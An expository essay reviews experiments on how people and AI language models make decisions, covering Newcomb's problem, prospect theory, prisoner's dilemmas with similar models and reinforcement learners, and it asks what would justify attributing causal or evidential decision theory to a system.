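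Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, asked about a less familiar subject, the trimming of horses' hooves, and used diagrams to show how each treatment worked. Detailed diagrams made people slightly less sceptical of treatments for the root cause, but they still preferred to treat the symptoms. That preference can be sensible. If each step in a causal chain succeeds 80% of the time, a treatment one step from the problem works 80% of the time, but one three steps away works only 51% of the time. People also seem to look for causes selectively. Hagmayer and Witteman (2016), in *The Role of Causal Explanation in Decision Making*, taught participants about artificial disorders and found that participants sought causal information only when it would point to a specific treatment.

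### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Newcomb's problem is a harder test, because the predictor's record makes the choice very strong evidence of something the choice can't affect. Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American*, with an argument for each side, and 652 readers wrote in with their choices in 1974. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson put it to 19 people in 1979. Some of them may have thought their choice could influence the earlier prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to prevent this in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992) by telling 40 participants that a computer program made the predictions from a database of earlier choices.

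A majority took one box every time. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the prediction, although they would deny believing that they could. The same paper reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment played for money. Only 3% of participants cooperated when they knew that the other player had defected, and 16% did when they knew that the other player had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know. A causal reasoner who would defect in the first two cases should also defect in the third. An evidential reasoner might well cooperate in the third, since her choice is a clue to the other player's only when she doesn't already know it. Quasi-magical thinking predicts the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't distinguish it from evidential reasoning.

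*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two further experiments. Participants imagined that a game show host offered them $1,000. A machine that had made two million predictions without an error had already predicted whether they would accept. If it had predicted a refusal, $1 million had gone into their bank account before the show. Otherwise, nothing had. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and accepting it is equivalent to two-boxing.

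| Study | Participants | One-boxed | Two-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American* | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

In the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine based its predictions on information it had collected about people before the show. This made it harder to suppose that the choice caused the prediction. But they also changed the comprehension questions. Participants in the first experiment worked out the payoffs only for when the machine was right, while those in the second also had to consider when it was wrong. The two experiments also recruited participants through different websites.

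The researchers suspect that the questions mattered more than the added sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had given a similar explanation and still found a one-boxing majority. They suggest that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about a wrong prediction stops them from doing so. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it, because nobody saw the new sentence with the old questions or the new questions without the new sentence. The researchers also excluded 71% of the people they recruited each time, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

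Even a faint belief that the choice affects the money can make one-boxing the causal choice. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that anyone facing the problem should give this idea some small probability. Let c be that probability, S the sure sum and L the larger one. If the choice does control the money, one-boxing is better by L − S. If it doesn't, one-boxing is worse by S. The expected advantage of one-boxing is:

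c × (L − S) − (1 − c) × S = c × L − S

One-boxing is better whenever c is above S/L, which is 0.1% when $1,000 and $1 million are at stake. Few instructions could push every participant's doubts below one in a thousand, so one-boxing for a million dollars is weak evidence that someone is reasoning evidentially.

Two-boxing is more informative here. An evidential reasoner who believes the machine's record should refuse the $1,000. Two thirds of participants in the second experiment took it, so those participants either weren't reasoning evidentially or didn't believe the record.

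### Good news and good choices

Causal decision theorists distinguish between the best choice to make and the best choice to learn that one has made. A two-boxer who accepts the theory should still hope to learn that she one-boxed, because one-boxers are almost always rich. The game show participants therefore also imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember their decision, and said which decision they would prefer to learn they had made.

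| | Preferred to learn they had one-boxed | Preferred to learn they had two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 84 one-boxers | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| First experiment, 15 two-boxers | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Second experiment, 31 one-boxers | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Second experiment, 61 two-boxers | 8.2% | 91.8% |

In the second experiment, only five of the 61 two-boxers gave the answer that causal decision theorists would give. The researchers conclude that ordinary two-boxers generally don't distinguish good news from good choices. If so, their choice matches causal decision theory, but their reasons differ from those of its defenders.

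Other readings are possible. Someone who doubts that the machine can predict her would be right to prefer the news that she took the $1,000, since she thinks the million is equally likely either way. Participants had also just made their choice, and may have thought they were being asked whether they stood by it. An experimenter could avoid this misunderstanding by asking about someone else, for example whether participants would rather hear that their sister had taken the $1,000 or refused it.

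The researchers also checked whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. They asked people whether they would rather have a pleasant experience in their past or their future, and asked the same about an unpleasant one. The answers had no association with how many boxes people took.

### An AI predictor and real money

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, in most cases for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing, depending on an earlier prediction. Participants were told that their choice couldn't change what was in Box B, but not how accurate the predictions were. For comparison, some participants were told that a random device had filled Box B. The AI made no real predictions. In the first study, for instance, it always "predicted" one box.

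In the second study, 45.0% of participants took one box when an AI had made the prediction, and 42.0% did so when they had first chatted with it. With the random device, 15.3% took one box, whether or not they had tried it beforehand. The first study found a smaller difference, 41% compared with 26%.

Nobody had a good reason to take one box with the random device, since leaving the dollar behind gave no evidence about what the other box held. Participants who did so must have misunderstood, been careless or liked the gamble. The same reasons presumably explain some of the one-boxing with the AI, so the AI accounts for about 27 to 30 percentage points of it in the second study.

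A weak belief in backward causation can't easily explain the rest. With $1 and $3 at stake, S/L is one third, so a risk-neutral causal reasoner would need to see a chance of at least 33% that her choice controlled the money.

Evidential reasoning might seem to explain it better, but the numbers don't quite fit. Let a be the probability that the AI predicts one box if she takes one, and b the probability that it predicts two if she takes both. Then her expected payoffs, by evidential reasoning, are:

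One box: a × $3

Both boxes: $1 + (1 − b) × $3

For a risk-neutral evidential reasoner, taking one box is better when a + b is above 4/3, which means accuracy above 66.7% if the AI is equally accurate for both choices. After choosing, and before seeing the result, participants estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had made. Their estimates averaged 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it. At 62.5%, midway between these averages, taking one box is worth $1.88 and taking both is worth $2.13, so a risk-neutral evidential reasoner with average beliefs should have taken both.

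The threshold depends on how she values the money. If her utility is the square root of the amount, it rises to 73%. If $1 is worth nothing to her and $3 is worth as much as $4, it falls to 50%, and one box becomes the better choice for her.

An evidential reasoner might also make mistakes. With the random device, taking two boxes was better by $1 under both kinds of reasoning, yet 15.3% of participants took one. If taking one box were worse by only 25 cents, about 39% would take one under the log-odds model of error from the common-ratio example. This is close to what Naito and Shirado found, so on average people behaved much like evidential reasoners who make errors.

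But an average can hide differences between participants. Suppose 45% of participants thought the AI was 80% accurate, and the rest thought it was 48% accurate. The average estimate would be about 62%, but only the first group should one-box under evidential reasoning. Even if people make errors, evidential reasoning predicts that those who think the AI is more accurate will one-box more often. Naito and Shirado found no reliable difference between the accuracy estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers.

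The estimates are incomplete because each participant judged the AI's accuracy only for the choice she had made. A one-boxer who gave 62% might think the AI would detect two-boxing 80% of the time. Her two probabilities, a and b, would then add up to 1.42, enough to justify one box. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask each participant for both probabilities.

The difference between the two probabilities and a single accuracy figure also matters for predictors that really work. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, the experimenters predicted 73% of participants' choices from their mouse movements before they chose. The movements also showed signs of indecision. If the predictor was right 73% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, evidential reasoning would favour one box even with amounts of $1 and $3. But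 a predictor can also reach 73% by always naming an option that 73% of people choose. In that case, its a and b add up to 1, and nobody's choice is evidence of what it predicted.

### The mixture model

Naito and Shirado explain their results by a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning. In their model, a person has some probability q of treating her choice as a sign of the prediction, and otherwise treats the two as independent. The model uses each participant's own accuracy estimate, and allows for errors. They compared four models on a standard measure of fit, on which lower scores are better:

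| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 830 |
| Causal reasoning only | 729 |
| Evidential reasoning only | 716 |
| Mixture | 713 |

The mixture did best, though it barely beat evidential reasoning alone. The estimate of q was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but both figures are very uncertain. The model gives an 83% probability that q was higher with the AI, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive. They had only one choice from each participant, so they couldn't estimate q for individuals.

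All four models seem to miss most of the effect. Going by the published percentages, a model with no theory of reasoning, which only used a separate share of one-boxers for the AI and for the random device, would score about 670. The mixture can't score this well because q makes no difference for someone who thinks the predictor is right half the time, since causal and evidential reasoning then both favor taking two boxes by a dollar. The AI therefore seems to have influenced people in some way that their accuracy estimates don't capture.

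Participants' explanations suggest several possible reasons for taking only Box B. One participant reasoned evidentially, writing that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to maximize his return was to "commit fully to Box B". Others expected the AI to predict that they would cautiously take both boxes, so they did the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing, so neither causal nor evidential decision theory supports their choice.

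The third study used hypothetical everyday cases. In one, a company has already decided whether to make you an offer, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere. Across the cases, 10.6% of participants gave up the extra benefit when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. One participant who declined the other interview said she "wouldn't want to jeopardize" the offer. She seems to have believed that her choice could still affect it, although the instructions ruled this out.

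In the fourth study, people played five rounds. For half of the participants, the AI always predicted two boxes, so anyone who took only one box got nothing. One-boxing in this group fell from about half to 30.6%, still twice the share with the random device. Under either theory, someone who had noticed the pattern should have taken both boxes.

### One rule, several rules or cues

No fixed rule fits all of these results without extra assumptions. If everyone reasoned causally, the AI's presence should have made no difference unless many people thought there was at least a 33% chance that they controlled the money. If everyone reasoned evidentially, few would have taken the $1,000 from the game show host. One can make either rule fit by assuming that people had unusual beliefs, but the experimenters didn't measure those beliefs well enough to check.

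Ninan notes that people who feel drawn to one-boxing don't usually feel drawn to giving up smoking in the medical version of the problem. This would count strongly against a fixed evidential rule without the tickle defence, which lets an evidential reasoner smoke.

A mixture of rules can fit any share of one-boxers, so it explains little until someone specifies what changes the mixture. The view that people choose from a toolbox of heuristics has the same problem. Nearly all the comparisons are also between different people, so if 43% of a group takes one box, the group could consist of 43% evidential reasoners and 57% causal ones, or of people who each waver between the two.

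The best current explanation is that people respond to cues in the particular problem. Comprehension questions about wrong predictions lead them to two-box by reminding them that the money is already either there or not. They one-box when the predictor seems to know them, because this makes the match between choice and prediction more salient. This explanation fits the large swings between similar experiments and the weak connection between one-boxing and beliefs about the predictor's accuracy. It is still loose, because researchers identified most of the cues after seeing the results.

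A better experiment would give the same people several versions of the problem, vary the predictor's accuracy and the comprehension questions separately, and ask each participant whether her choice could affect the money. Raising the prize in Box B from $3 to $30 would lower the evidential threshold from 66.7% to 51.7%, but it would also lower the probability of control that a causal reasoner needs to take only Box B, from 33% to 3%. Changing the stakes alone therefore wouldn't separate the theories.

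### Sensitivity to causes and causal decision theory

The experiments on causal structure show that people often distinguish causes from mere signs. To follow causal decision theory, a person must also use the right probabilities and weigh the outcomes by how much she wants them.

The probabilities depend on how common and how strong the causes are. In the town with the vitamin pills, a resident who takes the pill has a 60% chance of good health because half the residents eat carefully. If 80% did, her chance would be 78%. Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, gave participants a problem with a common cause and varied the cause's base rate. Participants' estimates after a choice resembled their estimates after an intervention, as Hagmayer and Sloman's theory predicts, but didn't reflect the base rates. In a second experiment that varied the strength of the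 causes, participants neglected the common cause. Nichols and Danks's students likewise picked the right fertilizer far more reliably than they judged its strength. For example, they rated a useless fertilizer as slightly harmful.

People can choose well without accurate probabilities when only one of the options is a cause of the outcome. Someone who knows only that a pill does nothing will rightly refuse to buy it, but she would need numbers if the pill helped a little and cost a lot.

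Evidential decision theory also requires people to pay attention to causes, because causal structure affects how much someone who already knows a good deal about herself can learn from her own act. A person who refuses the pill could therefore be following either theory or neither. Causal decision theory further requires her to disregard a non-causal correlation even when nothing she knows about herself explains it away. If she refuses the pill and then refuses the $1,000, she has responded to causes in the first choice but broken the causal rule in the second, unless she thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that refusing the money puts the million in her account.

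## Tests on trained AI systems

A language model's choices also come from learning. Developers train it to predict text, most of which people wrote, and then train it further with examples and rewards. Centaur was trained to predict what people choose, but researchers have also asked other models to make decisions. Nobody gave these models a rule for choosing under risk, so it's an open question whether any normative theory describes their choices. They are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, change one sentence, and ask again without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

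### Choices between gambles

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. o3 and Claude with extended thinking are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so every option had an expected value of 0.5 points. One version described the points as gains, and the other as losses prevented. Each model answered each version 25 times.

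| Scenario | Chose the certain option, loss version | Chose the certain option, gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Maritime crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version. The models' choices fit this in the first four scenarios, but the career scenario produced a large effect in the opposite direction.

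Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decision in mathematical notation, with no story. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers, and presenting the outcomes as losses or gains made no difference. When they had to pick one, they chose the certain option every time. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios.

However, the gain and loss versions of the stories differed in more than wording. In the gain version of the championship scenario, the game is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach who cares only about winning should take the certain half point when the game is tied, because any lead is enough to win and the other options give a lead only 50% or 25% of the time. When the team is 15 points behind, preventing another half point is useless, and an all-out attack at least sounds like a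 way to score. This scenario had the largest effect, yet an expected utility maximizer could easily have made the same choices as the models.

In the answers Payne quotes from the mathematical version, o3 treats value as proportional to points, which makes the three options equal by arithmetic. These answers show that the model can calculate, but they give little evidence about its attitude to risk.

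Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested whether prospect theory's formula fits language models. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and estimated the formula's parameters from the choices. Five models met their criteria for an acceptable fit: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B did not. The criteria were lenient, and no model scored above 0.225 on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

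A model with an acceptable fit also didn't necessarily choose as people do. In an earlier study of human participants, the formula multiplied losses by 2.63. Among the five models with an acceptable fit, the multiplier ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B, where losses hardly counted, to 4.00 for GPT-5-Mini.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. For each model, they found the percentage it treated as equivalent to a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely", and used the phrases closest to the original odds. The weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities still changed, especially in the smaller models. Part of the change may be due to imperfect matching, since there were only 14 phrases to choose from. But a small mismatch shouldn't make a model with stable preferences much more or less averse to losses.

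These results are no better for expected utility theory. Prospect theory's formula includes a version of expected utility as a special case, in which losses count the same as gains and probabilities are not distorted. If the general formula fits a model's choices badly, the special case can't fit them better.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a more orderly pattern. The researchers compared the choices of 20 language models with those of 360 Americans and of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. They used three basic pairs of gambles and varied the order, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation. They presented the gambles either as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

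The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the payoff maximizer's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the correlations were below 0.5, and their answers depended heavily on which gamble came first. Neither group closely resembled people, whose choices correlated with the payoff maximizer's at only 0.14. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, at 0.42.

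Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell in the conversational group, while a version of the same model trained for mathematics behaved like a payoff maximizer. When the gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs, people behaved more like a payoff maximizer and every leading model behaved less like one, though GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little.

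Payne found no systematic difference between reasoning models and the others, which seems to contradict this. This is probably because his options all had the same expected value, so even a model that calculated correctly had to choose on other grounds. Ge and colleagues used gambles in which one option had a higher expected value. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent calculation by switching off reasoning in the open models and telling the other two not to compute expected values. Together, the studies suggest that some recent models maximize expected payoff when they can calculate it and one option's is clearly highest, and that wording influences their choices much more otherwise.

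On three basic pairs of gambles, the models' choices match a normative theory more closely than most people's do, but these pairs can't test whether a model satisfies the theory's axioms in general. Maximizing expected payoff is also only one way to maximize expected utility, and models that have learned to solve mathematics problems may treat a choice between gambles as a mathematics problem.

### Newcomb-like questions

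Since the causal and evidential formulas agree about stated gambles, researchers need other questions to separate them. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), provides two kinds. Capability questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, for example about what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Attitude questions ask what one should do when the theories disagree. Capability does not determine attitude, since a philosophy student may apply causal decision theory perfectly and still reject it. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions.

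Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores tended to give more evidential answers to the attitude questions. Newer models show the same pattern, which Anthropic reported in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). The correlation between capability and a preference against causal answers has reached 0.97 among Anthropic's models, compared with about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

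Among models that did equally well on the capability questions about a given scenario, those with higher overall capability still gave more evidential answers about that scenario. Better understanding of the individual scenario therefore doesn't fully explain the trend, as it would if all models leaned equally towards evidential answers and the more capable ones were just better at working out which answers those are.

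It remains unclear why more capable models tend to favour one-boxing. They may find the evidential arguments more convincing, or their developers may have trained them on more text by people who favour it. Models also seem to defer to experts in some answers. In an informal test, Anthropic's Claude Fable took two boxes under an ordinary prompt, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think and consider its own position. A stated attitude that changes this easily is weak evidence that the model follows the same rule elsewhere.

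Emery Cooper, one of the set's authors, reviewed the 33 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 had not fully agreed with the evidential answer and found that 16 partly measured something other than the model's attitude toward the two theories. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give the same answer.

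On 13 of the other 17 questions, Cooper thinks evidential decision theory gives the same answer as functional decision theory, a third theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the medical version. So a model that gives "evidential" answers may be applying functional decision theory instead.

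*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested the leading models of early 2026 on both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The models took one box but chose to smoke. This rules out a simple evidential rule that avoids every act that is bad news. It fits functional decision theory, evidential decision theory with the tickle defence, and a model that has learned the popular answer to each problem. Familiar problems are especially poor evidence of which decision theory a model follows, because philosophers have published the problems, the arguments and their own verdicts many times.

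### Cooperation between similar models

A model's stated attitude may not predict what it does when it has something to gain. Kundu and colleagues therefore had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma for points. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximize its own points and gave a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. They collected ten answers at each similarity level.

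When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt stated a similarity level, six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at 100% similarity.

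A causal reasoner would defect at every percentage. An evidential reasoner's choice depends on how she interprets the percentage, X. The most common interpretation in the models' written reasoning was that the other player would match the model's choice with probability X and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − X, defecting is worth X + 3(1 − X), and cooperating is better only when X is above 75%.

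The researchers also raised the reward for facing a cooperator by 3 or 7 points, which changes both thresholds.

| | Original payoffs | 3 points more | 7 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold if the other player otherwise defects | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold if the other player otherwise does the opposite | 75% | 60% | 56% |
| Similarity at which models reached full or nearly full cooperation | 60–80% (six models) | 10–30% (three models) | 10–30% (three models) |

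The shift in Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma, the three models in the last two columns, is the study's best evidence of evidential reasoning. A model that merely cooperated with anyone it was told was similar would not be expected to accept a much lower percentage when the payoffs changed. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no important difference, as the evidential formula also predicts.

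Other results are harder to explain this way. In a later experiment, the prompt said the percentage measured how similarly the two players had behaved on a particular test. One of the tests was producing random coin tosses, which have no bearing on how someone will play a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the percentage was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as meaningless, but even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

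The mention of similarity may act partly as a cue for these models to cooperate. The prompt introduced it with "Here is the twist", which suggests that it should change the answer. The models' training data probably also included arguments that rational players who think alike should cooperate, a view the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. A model could repeat this argument whenever a prompt resembles the problems where it usually appears, whether or not the similarity is relevant.

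A model might also cooperate out of reciprocity, expecting a similar player to cooperate and returning the favour even if it loses a point. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given in the written reasoning, and found that individual gain was common while concern for joint welfare was mostly absent. This is some evidence against reciprocity, if the written reasons produced the choice. Functional decision theory would also recommend cooperating with a close enough copy.

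One could separate some of these explanations by telling the model that the other player has already cooperated, as Shafir and Tversky did with people. An evidential reasoner should then defect. A model that reciprocates should still cooperate, as should one that reacts to the word "similar". Kundu and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether models predicted that the other player would reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether it was the same model. That makes simple favouritism towards the same model a less likely explanation.

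### Learning from rewards

A system trained entirely by reward isn't trained on philosophical texts, so its choices can't be copies of published arguments. James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such systems mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their learners keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In these environments, rewards depend on both the action the learner takes and its policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action.

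Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem over and over against a predictor that knows its policy but can't foresee any particular choice. If the learner currently takes one box 60% of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box 60% of the time. The average rewards are then:

One box: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000

Two boxes: 0.6 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $601,000

Taking two boxes looks better by $1,000 however often the predictor fills the $1,000,000 box. So the learner takes two boxes more and more often, and the predictor fills that box less and less often. The learner ends up with $1,000 a round, when always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000 a round.

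Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that if a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the learner still takes is a best action given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking two boxes is ratifiable but always taking one is not, because a learner with a one-boxing policy would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes on a single occasion. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the learner can't converge to an optimal policy however long it trains.

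They may also fail to converge. Suppose a learner must go to Aleppo or Damascus each day, and Death waits in whichever city the learner is more likely to choose. If the learner favours Aleppo, it keeps meeting Death there, and its estimate for Aleppo falls until it favours Damascus, where the same thing happens. Choosing each city half the time is ratifiable, but a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't stay at an even split. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but also that in some environments even learners that adjust their probabilities gradually will normally not converge to it.

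The learner that ends up taking two boxes looks like a causal reasoner, but the same learning rule can also produce behavior that looks like evidential reasoning. If the predictor can foresee each individual choice with 99% accuracy, the rounds in which the learner takes one box pay $990,000 on average and the rounds in which it takes both pay $11,000, so it learns to take one box.

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory describes how the learner chooses, because it has no model of the predictor and doesn't distinguish between what an action causes and what it indicates. One could argue that the learner is an evidential reasoner, since the average reward after an action estimates a conditional expectation. But an evidential reasoner who understood the first predictor would treat her choice as evidence of her policy, and so of what was in the box, and the learner's averages leave this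 out.

These theorems apply to learners that estimate the value of each action, but developers mostly use other methods to train language models on rewards. The theorems still show that a system's choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on which predictors it encountered in training, and that the choice alone doesn't reveal a general rule.

### What would justify attributing a theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) treats an agent's act as depending on both the decision theory it follows and its beliefs about the situation. A language model or person that takes one box in Newcomb's problem might therefore be a causal reasoner that believes its choice influences what is in the box.

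A researcher also needs evidence of how the model understands the problem. For instance, the researcher can ask the model how likely the box is to be full if the model learns that it took only one box, and how likely if someone forces it to take only one. An evidential reasoner's choices should follow the first answer, and a causal reasoner's should follow the second.

The pattern must also hold across many cases. The choice should stay the same when a problem is reworded without changing its probabilities or payoffs, but switch when the stakes cross roughly the threshold the formula gives. When a model is told that two things are correlated, its choice should depend, as its theory requires, on whether one causes the other, they share a cause, or they share a cause already disclosed to the model.

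The similarity experiments partly meet the requirement about stakes, since three models responded to higher payoffs in roughly the right way. They fail the requirement about wording, because some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference between the players instead of a similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at 100% similarity under the first prompt, but it cooperated at high rates at about 60% similarity and above when the prompt said which test produced the score, even if the test was a series of coin tosses.

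Tests like these would not show whether the system computes anything like the formula. The system's written reasoning is some evidence, but it isn't a direct record of the computation. According to Payne, o3 correctly calculated the expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios. In the answers he quotes, it wrote that the values were equal and then chose based on considerations such as deterrence.

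Researchers could get better evidence from inside the system. They would look for activity that represents how likely an outcome is given the act, and for separate activity that represents how likely the outcome would be if something forced the act. As in the brain, a signal that tracks value would not be enough. Researchers would then alter one of the two representations and see whether the choice changed as the theory predicts. Ballesta and colleagues did something similar when they stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, but the experiment is more practical in a language model, where researchers with access can record every unit and change any of them. The experiments on gambles and similarity relied instead on the models' answers and written reasoning.

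A claim that a model follows a decision theory must also specify the model's prompt and training. Prompts can change a model's answer to Newcomb's problem, and further training can move a model from the conversational group to the reasoning group. So a researcher might be justified in calling a model with a certain prompt an evidential reasoner, but not every product built on that model.

### Rough attributions

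These conditions may seem too strict. Economists don't require them when they use expected utility as an as-if model, and someone who wants to know whether two trading programs will cooperate may not care how either computes its choice. On this view, a theory describes a system well enough if it predicts the system's behaviour in the cases that matter, and it can do so more or less well. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) develops a graded measure of this sort and applies it to language models, with expected utility maximization as a stated standard.

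Attribution can be useful without being exact. Ge and colleagues fitted a four-parameter formula to some of the choices between stated gambles and used it to predict others. For the three leading reasoning models, the correlation between predictions and choices was between 0.96 and 1.00. To predict which of two similar gambles GPT-5.1 will choose, one can work out which has the higher expected payoff.

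The formula's parameters are less informative than its predictions. When Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of it to their human participants, both fitted about equally well, but the exponent on money was 0.04 in one and 0.87 in the other. The first value implies extreme risk aversion and the second only slight risk aversion. Even if the formula approximates a system's choices well, its parameters are therefore not reliable evidence of the system's attitudes.

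A rough attribution of a decision theory also has to predict behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. "Cooperates when told that similarity is above 70%" describes several of the models about as well as evidential decision theory does, as long as the payoffs stay fixed. When the payoffs rise, only the evidential formula correctly predicts that the threshold will fall. It is therefore reasonable to call DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly evidential in prisoner's dilemmas with a stated similarity, but those results don't indicate what it would do in a medical version of Newcomb's problem.

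GPT-5.4 mini looks just as clearly causal, since it defected at every level of similarity and its written reasoning often treated the other player's choice as beyond its control. But a model that always defects in a prisoner's dilemma would have made the same choices. A researcher could distinguish the two by telling the model that the other player will see its move and copy it. Cooperating would then cause the other player to cooperate, so a causal reasoner should switch to cooperating.
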